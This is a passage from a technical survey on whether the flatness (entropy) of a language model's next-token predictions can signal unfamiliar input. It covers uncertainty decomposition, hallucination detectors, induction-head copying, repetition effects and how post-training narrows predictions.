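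A second group, which Stolfo and colleagues discovered and named "token frequency neurons", changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, moving the prediction towards or away from the unigram distribution. When the researchers ablated one of these neurons in Pythia 410M, entropy tended to fall and the prediction moved further from the unigram distribution, so the neuron normally flattens the prediction. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The researchers infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

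Language models therefore have components that can produce the fallback in the third premise. But Stolfo and colleagues ran these experiments on web text and repeated passages, and did not test whether unfamiliar text activates the neurons. The hedging neuron responds strongly to repetition, which the model recognises very well. Stolfo and colleagues also caution that other components probably regulate confidence, and that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence.

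### Rising entropy in a model's own text

Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the whole argument. A language model is trained to predict each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from its own previous output, which contains small errors that human text would not. Each error makes the context a little less like the training data and makes further errors more likely. A long generated passage is therefore a natural test of how predictions change as the context becomes less familiar.

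The researchers used models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, and let it continue the texts. Each story was preceded by its writing prompt, and each solution by its problem. For each combination of model and dataset, they averaged the entropy at every step over 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. They then compared these averages with the model's surprisal at the same positions in the human-written texts.

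Entropy on the models' own text rose with each further stretch, while surprisal on the human text stayed level or fell slightly, so the gap between the two widened. Position in the text alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in entropy.

Larger models were not much better at avoiding this on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues define calibration error as the difference between average entropy on generated text and average surprisal on human text, and describe its relation to model size as

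error ∝ (model size)^b

They estimated b at about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. At those values, a model ten times larger would have about 11% less error on prose and 50% less on code. Error on prose fell faster with size in the newer families, which had exponents of about −0.13, or 26% less error for a tenfold increase.

To explain the difference between prose and code, they analyse a simplified model that continues normally until it generates a token that it saw only once in training. From then on, it draws from a high-entropy "derailed" distribution. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α and the model trains on m tokens, the chance of generating such a rare token at each step is proportional to

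m^(1/α − 1)

For α close to 1, as in prose, this hardly falls as m grows. For code, where they measured α = 1.5, it falls as m^(−0.33), close to the exponent they observed. The calculation explains how often a model would derail, but it assumes that an unfamiliar token leads to a flat prediction, so it isn't evidence that it does.

The measurements are some evidence that unfamiliar input flattens the prediction, but they have limits. The context became unfamiliar only through the model's own mistakes, and a legal contract or a text in a rare language might have a different effect. The rise also doesn't occur in all generated text. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell over the course of an answer, though differences in tasks and sampling may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues mainly studied base models, and found that post-training lowered entropy, making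 it too low in the largest models.

### Whether confidence can grow far from the data

A mathematical result about classifiers suggests that unfamiliar inputs can instead produce confident predictions. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, within each of which the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

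Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. From some point on, tx stays within a single region, where the logit of class k is

f_k(tx) = t (v_k · x) + a_k

with fixed v_k and a_k. Unless two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope, the leading class's advantage over every other grows in proportion to t, and the softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1. With two classes whose slopes differ by 0.1, and ignoring the constants, the leader has 73% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. The proof needs only a mild condition on the network and holds for almost every starting direction.

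Hein and colleagues also tested this on trained image classifiers by scaling up random noise images until the maximum probability reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range. The researchers point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with such limits. This helps reconcile it with the findings of Kang and colleagues, whose theoretical analysis covers only inputs of limited size.

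The proof does not apply to transformers. A user can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot multiply their values by a thousand. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, is also not linear within regions. Even if the final activations grew without limit, normalisation would cancel the growth. Replacing x with tx in the LayerNorm formula multiplies the numerator by t and the denominator by almost exactly t, so the logits hardly change.

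Normalisation also cancels shrinkage, which complicates Kang and colleagues' explanation. If all of a transformer's final activations became ten times smaller, LayerNorm would restore their size and the prediction would be no flatter. A modified version of the explanation could still hold if the part of the activations that depends on the input shrinks relative to the constant part. The constant part would then dominate after normalisation and could produce the default prediction. Kang and colleagues did find similar patterns in small image networks with layer normalisation, but those networks are quite different from a large language model.

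Normalisation does not guarantee a flat prediction. It limits how large the logits can become, but the limit must still allow the very confident predictions that models routinely make on ordinary text. An unfamiliar input whose activations point in a suitable direction can produce an equally confident prediction. *Distribution Prompting* confirms that strange inputs can produce either flat or confident predictions. The paper optimised "soft prompts", which replace tokens with freely adjustable numbers and so correspond to no real text, to make four language models produce distributions of a chosen entropy. The distributions came closer to targets with very low or very high entropy than to those in between.

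## Flat predictions on ordinary text

A flat distribution is often the right prediction. Training rewards a model for matching the true distribution of continuations, so a good model's predictions are flat wherever ordinary text could continue in many ways. A check that treats flatness as a sign of unfamiliar input can raise a false alarm at any of these places.

### Open continuations, stated odds and empty prompts

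"My name is" is a very common phrase, but many names could follow it. If 500 first names were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 500, or 6.2 nats. That is about the same as the entropy of a prediction based only on the token frequencies of Reddit stories, without the prompt. The actual entropy should be lower, because some names are much more common than others.

Adding a few words to a prompt can remove most of the uncertainty about the next token. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) contrast "Vänern is", which has many natural continuations, with "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one ("Sweden"). They also note that models often have high entropy after a full stop, where a new sentence can begin in many ways.

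Some prompts state the odds. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models a sentence in which Tommy blindly grabs a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The sentence stops just before the colour. Red and blue should each get about half the probability, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. GPT-4o gave red 99.7%. If the rest went to blue, the entropy of its prediction was only 0.02 nats.

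On prompts of this kind, the eight base models that Lovering and colleagues tested gave the two colours only 30–54% of the probability between them. Post-training raised that share in all eight, but it also cut the entropy over the two colours by an average of 0.35 nats. None of the post-trained models came as close to the stated odds as a simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour. Stated odds are therefore more likely to cause a false alarm in a base model, while a post-trained model's prediction may be much more peaked than the odds justify.

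At the start of a text, the model's only input is a marker that a new text has begun. Its best prediction is based on how often each token opens a document in the training data. Documents open in many ways, so the probability is spread over many tokens. The input is still familiar, because training documents begin with the same marker.

What a model writes from an empty prompt depends on its training. When the most likely token is always chosen, the base version of Llama 3 8B writes a multiple-choice arithmetic problem, Mistral's base model writes a guide to things to do in Tulsa, and Google's Gemma repeats a special marker. A useful baseline for the first token is therefore the same model's prediction at the start of other texts.

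### Many wordings of one answer

A model can put most of its probability on one answer but spread it over several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how strings that express the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. One example is a multiple-choice question about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, so "whirlpool bath" may end up with less probability than "puddle".

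The same competition raises entropy. Suppose a model is asked for the most populous nation in North America and puts all its probability on answers that name the United States. It gives 0.4 to "USA", 0.4 to "United" and 0.2 to "The" as the first token. The entropy is 1.05 nats, close to that of three equally likely tokens, although every answer names the same country. "United States" and "United States of America" begin with the same tokens, so they compete only after the word "States".

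Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on an easy set of school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition:

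SFC = Σ [P(all wordings of the option) − P(the option as listed)]

where the sum runs over the listed options. The competition can't change which option wins if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If the top two have 0.5 and 0.2 and everything unlisted has 0.1, for example, the runner-up can reach at most 0.3. But even this harmless amount of competition makes the distribution flatter.

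Semantic entropy avoids such false alarms by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The user samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example in which four answers agree and a fifth contradicts them, so the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

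### Questions with disputed or unknown answers

Plain factual questions can also produce flat predictions, for example when sources disagree. A 2016 survey put the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the older figure of 1,622. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports what OpenAI's models predicted after "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is 1,". The entropies below are calculated from those probabilities.

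| Model and prompt | "611" | "622" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75.29% | 23.68% | about 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, after a sentence about having $1,622 in the bank | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0.63 |

The sentence about the bank balance is ordinary and irrelevant to the mountain. It raised GPT-4o's entropy fifteenfold because the model had learned both the current and the outdated height, and the number in the prompt made the outdated one the more likely answer.

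A model may spread its probability more widely when it has never learned the answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model's output distribution tends to be more uniform on difficult questions it can't answer. The prompt "The middle name of the village's first postmaster was" is ordinary English, but the model may never have learned the name.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one distribution

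Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world or the text itself, such as uncertainty about which name follows "My name is". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra training or context would let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, such as uncertainty about the postmaster's middle name, and more data can reduce it.

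A common way to separate them, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes, uses many versions of a model that all fit the training data. Write p_θ for the prediction of the version with parameters θ, and p̄ for the average prediction. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_θ) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy each version has on its own. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the next token y and the parameters, which is large when the versions disagree.

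Suppose there are just two versions, and the next word is either "heads" or "tails":

| Prompt | Version A: heads | Version B: heads | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin that nobody has tossed yet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A past toss whose result is on record | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows. A user with a single language model sees only one distribution, and a model can also give 50% for the recorded toss, so no measure of the distribution's shape can tell the two cases apart. Comparing versions of the model would help, but this is rarely practical because large language models have so many parameters and developers often keep them private.

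The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the question. For someone who wants to know the height of Mount Bartle Frere, GPT-3.5's uncertainty is epistemic, because the mountain has been surveyed. For someone predicting the next token of a random web page about the mountain, it is aleatoric, because some pages do give the height as 1,622. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* makes the general point that the boundary depends on the choice of inputs, outputs and models.

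The uncertainty caused by unfamiliar input is mostly epistemic. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) says that epistemic uncertainty arises when a prompt is outside the training distribution or concerns a subject the model has seen too little of. But the second case includes obscure facts in ordinary sentences. A method that perfectly separated the two kinds of uncertainty would therefore remove the false alarms from names and coins, but not the one from the postmaster example.

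### Using a larger model to label the uncertainty

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty at individual tokens. Nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary text, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. They ran LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles newer than its training data and selected positions where its entropy was between 2 and 3 (apparently in bits, so 1.4 to 2.1 nats). They then ran LLaMA 30B or 65B on the same text. Where the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic. Where it was also between 2 and 3, they labelled the uncertainty aleatoric. They left out the positions in between.

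They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the smaller model's activations alone. To make the test harder, they balanced the two classes and the tokens that came just before each position. They trained the probes only on Wikipedia, then also tested them on other kinds of text. The table shows the AUROCs, including those for a pair of models from the Pythia family:

| Score and test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
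|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Wikipedia | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| Probe, questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Probe, code | 82% | 79% | 67% |
| Probe, European Parliament proceedings | 79% | 81% | 76% |
| Smaller model's entropy, Wikipedia | 54% | 54% | 59% |

The smaller model's entropy did little better than guessing, partly because the positions were selected to have similar entropies. Across all positions, though, the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. Still, among predictions that are about equally flat, the activations are a good clue to the cause and the exact entropy is almost no help.

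The probes classified 85–86% of the Wikipedia positions correctly for LLaMA. Accuracy fell to about 75% for the 7B and 65B pair when the test included the intermediate cases and used a threshold of 1 bit. That is closer to what a user could expect, though the classes are also much less balanced in real text.

Another of their methods needs neither a larger model nor any training. It gives the model the prompt followed by one of its own guesses, then a marker for a new document, then the prompt again. The researchers expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge, and to ignore it if many continuations were possible. They repeated this with several guesses and used the lowest entropy as the score. The AUROC was 61–71% for pairs of LLaMA models, but 53–54% for Pythia.

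The scheme also labels uncertainty aleatoric when both models lack the knowledge to predict the next token, which is a weakness for unfamiliar input. Both models in a pair were trained on much the same data, so a text unlike anything in that data could easily produce uncertain predictions from both. The scheme would then put that text in the same class as "My name is".

*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty correlated more closely with surprisal than with entropy, while aleatoric uncertainty correlated more closely with entropy. This suggests that entropy is a weaker guide than surprisal to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that unfamiliar input should cause.

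Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem for error detectors. "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), doesn't name a sport, so even a model that has learned every champion has to spread its probability across several answers. The paper estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question rather than from sampled answers, because sampled answers also depend on what the model has learned. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses an estimate of ambiguity to adjust scores such as maximum probability and semantic entropy, which would otherwise predict errors on ambiguous questions too often. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) studies models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and treats disagreement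 among the experts as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar input

Much of this research aims to catch wrong answers, which is a different task from recognising unfamiliar input. For example, a language model handled a sentence about a dropped "fnurzle" well even though the word is invented, while GPT-4o got a familiar question about a mountain wrong when the prompt mentioned a bank balance first.

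The Calibrated Entropy Score, which Villani and colleagues propose, detects false answers from the entropies of their tokens. The method starts with a set of answers that a judge has accepted as true and pools the entropies of all their tokens. Let F(h) be the share of these entropies that are no higher than h. For a new answer with mean entropy h̄ and maximum entropy h_max, the score is

CES = √(F(h̄) × F(h_max))

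If the mean is higher than 70% of the pooled entropies and the maximum is higher than 99% of them, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99) = 0.83. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be false.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. The token entropies of true and false answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the differences were usually small. At the median, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 10 percentage points. On Llama 3 8B, the score's AUROC ranged from 57% to 79%, depending on the question set. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score.

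The perplexity of the answer did about as well as the new score, with AUROCs within roughly two points on every set of questions for Llama 3 8B. The models always chose the most likely token, so each token's surprisal was minus the logarithm of the maximum probability. In this setting, perplexity is therefore another measure of the distribution's shape.

The score works poorly on answers shorter than ten tokens, and it can't detect errors that the model makes with full confidence. Semantic entropy can't detect these errors either, since it is zero if every sampled answer repeats the same mistake. The results are good evidence that flat predictions accompany some false answers, but they aren't evidence about unfamiliar input, because each reference distribution came from the same set of questions as the answers it was used to judge.

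Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, seem to bring the two tasks together. They treat each next-token prediction as a classification and adapt two OOD detectors from image classifiers. One of them, fDBD, measures how far the model's final activations would have to move before another token became the most likely. For the leading token 1 and a rival token c, with logits z₁ and z_c, the distance is approximately

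(z₁ − z_c) / ‖w₁ − w_c‖

where w₁ and w_c are the weights that turn the activations into the two logits. The method scales this distance by the size of the activations, then averages it over the rivals and over all the tokens in the answer. A small average suggests a wrong answer.

The researchers tested two models on one set of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Their two detectors had AUROCs of 66–78%, compared with 62–73% for perplexity and 59–70% for semantic entropy based on three samples. The advantage over perplexity can shrink on questions with very short answers.

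These were ordinary benchmark questions, and Liu and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the flagged answer was wrong. They didn't test whether the scores rise on unfamiliar prompts. Their adaptation also weakened the detectors' link to the training data. The original detectors use the average activations of the training examples. Liu and colleagues couldn't compute that average for a language model, so they used the point where all the logits are as equal as possible, which is zero for the Llama model. The numerator of the distance is the top token's lead in logits, which also determines how peaked the distribution is. The adapted score therefore measures how far the top token leads the others, and a familiar question with a disputed answer can lower it as much as an unfamiliar question can.

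## Confident predictions on unusual text

The check can miss unusual inputs because a model's predictions can be sharply peaked on text unlike anything in its training data. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% is an early example of high confidence on unusual input. Language models can also make confident predictions on unusual text because they can copy from earlier in the prompt and pick up an unfamiliar format from a few examples. Most of them have also gone through post-training, which tends to make their predictions more peaked whatever the input.

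### Copying from earlier in the prompt

The transom prompt, which repeats one word 1,700 times, is unlike almost any real document. After a few repetitions, though, anyone could guess the next word. Language models make this guess largely with induction heads, which are attention heads that have learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describe the mechanism. Suppose a prompt reads "transom gravy violin transom" and the model has to predict the next word.

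1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "gravy" now also holds the information that "transom" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "transom", with this information at every earlier position. The match is at "gravy", so that position gets most of the head's attention.
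3. The head raises the logit of "gravy".

The mechanism needs two layers because nothing connects the positions of "gravy" and the second "transom" until the previous-token head links them. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean or on whether they have ever appeared together before. Researchers even use random tokens to find induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) repeats a random sequence of tokens in a model's input and measures, at each token of the second copy, how much attention a head pays to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

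When every word is "transom", every match leads to the same prediction. Copying can then produce a confident prediction even if all tokens start out equally likely. If all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens had equal logits and copying raised one logit by 15, that token would have a probability of 98.5%, and the entropy would fall from 10.8 nats to 0.24.

Repeating a sentence can lead a model to predict it confidently, even though the resulting text is unusual. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave a model a short introduction followed by copies of "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." The probability of each token in the sentence rose rapidly from copy to copy and then levelled off, in a nearly deterministic pattern.

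Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, also tracked entropy. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and always chose the most likely next token. For 82% of 16,000 sentences, the output ended in a loop. They then made a second set of prompts that contained only the looping text, written out twice, and followed both sets through ten further repetitions. Entropy settled at low values in both sets, but when the prompt contained only the looping text, it started much higher and dropped quickly after the second repetition.

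In both sets of prompts, two attention heads contributed to the loops and became most active once the text contained two copies. In the second set, a few other heads worked against the loop, and their influence grew with each repetition. The hedging neuron that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also counteracts copying by raising entropy on repeated text. These opposing components weaken the effect of repetition, but the predictions still become very confident.

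### Very long repetition

Copying can fail when the repetition is very long. Researchers reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word, eventually produced unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the way a model detects the start of a text.

In many models, attention heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, so the model has to identify that token. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so the heads can attend only to the token itself, and this marks it as the first. Late in a long run of "transom", nearly all the earlier tokens are also "transom", so the result is almost the same as for a first token. The model then treats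 the repeated word as the start of a text.

Yona and colleagues also prove that if a fixed introduction precedes n copies of a token, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that token alone as n grows. This happens because the introduction gets a shrinking share of the attention. If attention were spread evenly, a ten-token introduction would get half of it after ten copies and 1% after 990.

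Repeating a word created a false attention sink after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words never created one in LLaMA-2. In one example, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating "poem" and began an essay on the United States in the nineteenth century, which soon began to repeat itself too.

The researchers did not measure entropy, but their result suggests that it should rise again. A document that opens with the single word "transom" could continue in many ways, so a prediction that approaches this case should become flatter. A check for flatness might therefore miss 50 repetitions but catch 5,000.

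False attention sinks don't explain every failure on repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) rules them out as the reason five small Llama and Qwen models miscount repeated words. Gemini 1.5 also failed at simple counting and copying in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), and newer systems still have trouble with copying.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models copy strings of letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they sometimes stopped early or kept going far too long. In a random string, the last few letters show how far the copy has got. In a run of 1,000 identical letters, the last few letters are the same after 500 as after 1,000, but the correct next token is another letter in the first case and a stop marker in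 the second. A model that keeps predicting the same letter can therefore be right hundreds of times and then confidently wrong when the copy should end.

Guo and colleagues also prove that in one class of transformers, extra repetitions eventually stop changing any of the logits. The proof relies on rounding. A calculator that keeps only three significant digits gives 1,000 + 1 = 1,000, so adding more ones never changes the total. In the same way, the sums inside attention stop changing once the run is long enough. Entropy then stops changing too, so it can't reflect further growth in the prompt. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the method many current models use to represent position, but small RoPE models also failed to copy long runs in the paper's experiments.

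### Adapting to an odd format

A prompt can become predictable without repeating itself word for word. Suppose it lists invented objects and their weights in the form "fnurzle >> 7 ;; prang >> 12 ;;". The names and numbers stay hard to guess, but after a few entries the model can confidently predict ">>" and ";;". The average entropy falls, even though the list as a whole is still unlike anything in the training data.

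A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model starts by treating 100 separators as equally likely and gives this initial guess the weight of one observation. After it has seen the same separator n times, and no other, the probability of that separator is

p = (n + 0.01) / (n + 1)

The other 99 share the rest equally.

| Times seen | Probability of the separator | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of choices |
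|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.61 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 2.97 | 19 |
| 4 | 80.2% | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| 19 | 95.1% | 0.42 | 1.5 |

Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but researchers have measured the same kind of adaptation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) averaged the surprisal at each position over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. Researchers often summarize such a curve by how much surprisal falls from the 50th token to the 500th. Removing induction heads makes this drop smaller, so copying accounts for part of it.

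Those texts came from ordinary training data, but *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models artificial sequences of tokens, which they learned to predict from the prompt alone. When the researchers removed the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The study measured accuracy, which doesn't give the entropy of the predictions, but it shows that models can quickly learn the structure of sequences that no person would write.

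Yang and colleagues tracked a measure closer to entropy, the branching factor, which is the average effective number of choices per generated token. They let models write, replaced everything up to a certain point with random tokens, and let the models continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement, then fell again as the models wrote on, even though the random tokens were still in the context. It also usually fell after prompts of 256 to 512 random tokens. This happened in both base and post-trained models.

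The models added their own text after the random tokens, which made part of the context more familiar, so the experiment doesn't isolate adaptation to the random tokens. But it does show that the signal can fade while the unusual input is still there. A user who averages entropy over a long answer could miss a warning that was clear in the first few tokens.

### How post-training narrows predictions

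Yang and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models. They estimated the branching factor from 50 outputs per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.9. Top-p sampling at this threshold keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and discards the rest, so the reported figures are lower than those for the full distribution. Discarding rare tokens may also keep the output from becoming erratic, which could help explain why the branching factor fell in these tests while entropy rose in the continuations that Cao and colleagues studied.

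The branching factor was typically two to five times higher in base models than in post-trained ones. At the start of an answer, it could be ten times higher, for example 12 in the base model and 1.2 after post-training. This corresponds to a drop in entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats. A prediction with 95% on one token and 5% on another has roughly the lower entropy.

The ratio between base and post-trained models was largest for prompts made of random tokens, where it reached ten. This is a serious problem for the check, because random tokens are about the clearest case of unusual input. One likely reason for the high ratio is that the researchers put each prompt for a post-trained model into that model's usual chat template, so a familiar signal to begin an answer came right after the random text.

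Some of the signal remains. In another test, models received a task, a partial plan and then a message about how the plan was going. Replacing an expected message with random noise or with news that the plan had failed raised the branching factor. The increase was smaller in models with heavier post-training.

The main cause of the narrowing differs between models. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. They then often use a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour answers that people prefer. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate series of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered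 it to about 2.2.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards stock phrases such as "Sure", after which even a base model would be confident. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with a small post-trained model supplying a word whenever the base model had low confidence. The branching factor dropped quickly, and most of the supplied words came near the beginning of the answers.

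Sampling settings can also hide the difference between base and post-trained models. At temperature 0.6, on science and mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version.

### What a post-trained model's probabilities mean

Post-training also changes what the probabilities are for. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating a distribution from predicting a response. A base model should give each continuation of a text a probability that matches how often it occurs. A chatbot is supposed to give the best response, even if people would write many others.

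These aims conflict even for a coin. Suppose a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, and a model says "heads" with probability p. The chance that it is right is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, guessing heads 60% of the time gives an accuracy of 52%, while always guessing heads gives 60%. A model rewarded for correct guesses should therefore put all its probability on heads, even though the coin still lands tails 40% of the time. GPT-4o did something similar when it gave a 99.7% probability of drawing red from a bag with 99 red marbles and 98 blue ones.

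Training on rewards creates this pressure directly, because the average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best response. Developers limit the effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier distribution. If p₀(y) is the earlier probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of a KL penalty, the best new distribution is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

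If two responses were equally likely before and one has a reward that is higher by 1, then with β = 0.2 the one with the higher reward becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other. Its probability rises from 50% to 99.3%, and the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.04. A slight preference for one wording could have this effect even if both responses are equally true.

Supervised fine-tuning can do the same without any reward. Wagner and Abend point out that if the example answers are best guesses, a model that imitates them perfectly will also produce best guesses.

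A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so. Lovering and colleagues (2024) and Cao and colleagues (2025) also found that post-training can make models put too much probability on a few options. Calibration is an average over a particular set of questions, so a model that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions could still be overconfident on unusual ones.

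### Confidence from a small amount of extra training

A model can become much more confident without learning anything new about most texts. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on just 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, repeating the set 20 times until the models predicted it almost perfectly. They then measured the models' predictions on 300 other texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News.

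| Model | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of choices | Mean probability of top token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 2.41 | 11 | 48.4% | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hyperfitted | 1.01 | 2.8 | 74.4% | 103 |
| DeepSeek 7B, original | 2.41 | 11 | 49.1% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, hyperfitted | 0.91 | 2.5 | 74.5% | 94.7 |

The paper gives entropies without a unit, so treating them as bits in the table is an assumption. If they are in bits, Llama's original entropy of 3.47 is close to its mean surprisal of 3.71 bits, as expected of a base model. On average, the hyperfitted models give about three-quarters of the probability to their top token. They may give it nearly all the probability at many positions, as Carlsson and colleagues write.

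Accuracy did not justify the extra confidence. Llama's entropy fell by more than half, while its mean surprisal on the same texts rose from 2.57 nats to 4.63. In one passage, a hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" a probability near zero but, once that word had appeared, gave "United" 92.8%. Neither word was in the 2,000 passages.

The model's top token also depends partly on chance. When the researchers trained Llama on the same passages in a different order, the resulting models had different top tokens at around 30% of positions. Yet hyperfitting improved the text the models generated. When Llama always chose its top token, people judged its longer continuations at least as good as the human original 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6% before hyperfitting. Developers may therefore have good reasons to make a model's predictions more peaked, even though this makes entropy less useful for detecting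 unusual input.

### When a peaked prediction is a warning

A single confident prediction is no reason to suspect unusual input, because many tokens in ordinary text, such as word endings, are easy to predict. An unusually long run of confident predictions may be a reason for suspicion.

Repetitive output can be a sign of unfamiliar input. *Nougat* (2023) describes a model that converts page images from scientific papers into text. The model got stuck repeating itself on 1.5% of test pages, and more often on documents from outside its domain. Its training data was almost entirely in English, and pages in non-Latin scripts made it repeat itself immediately.

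The developers detect loops from the largest logit at each step. They calculate its variance over windows of 15 tokens, then the variance of those variances from a given point to the end of the output. If this second variance falls below 6.75 and stays there, they classify the output as a loop. Because the method measures how steady the logits are, it doesn't need a cut-off for confidence itself. It can also catch loops that a search for identical sentences would miss because a few words change each time.

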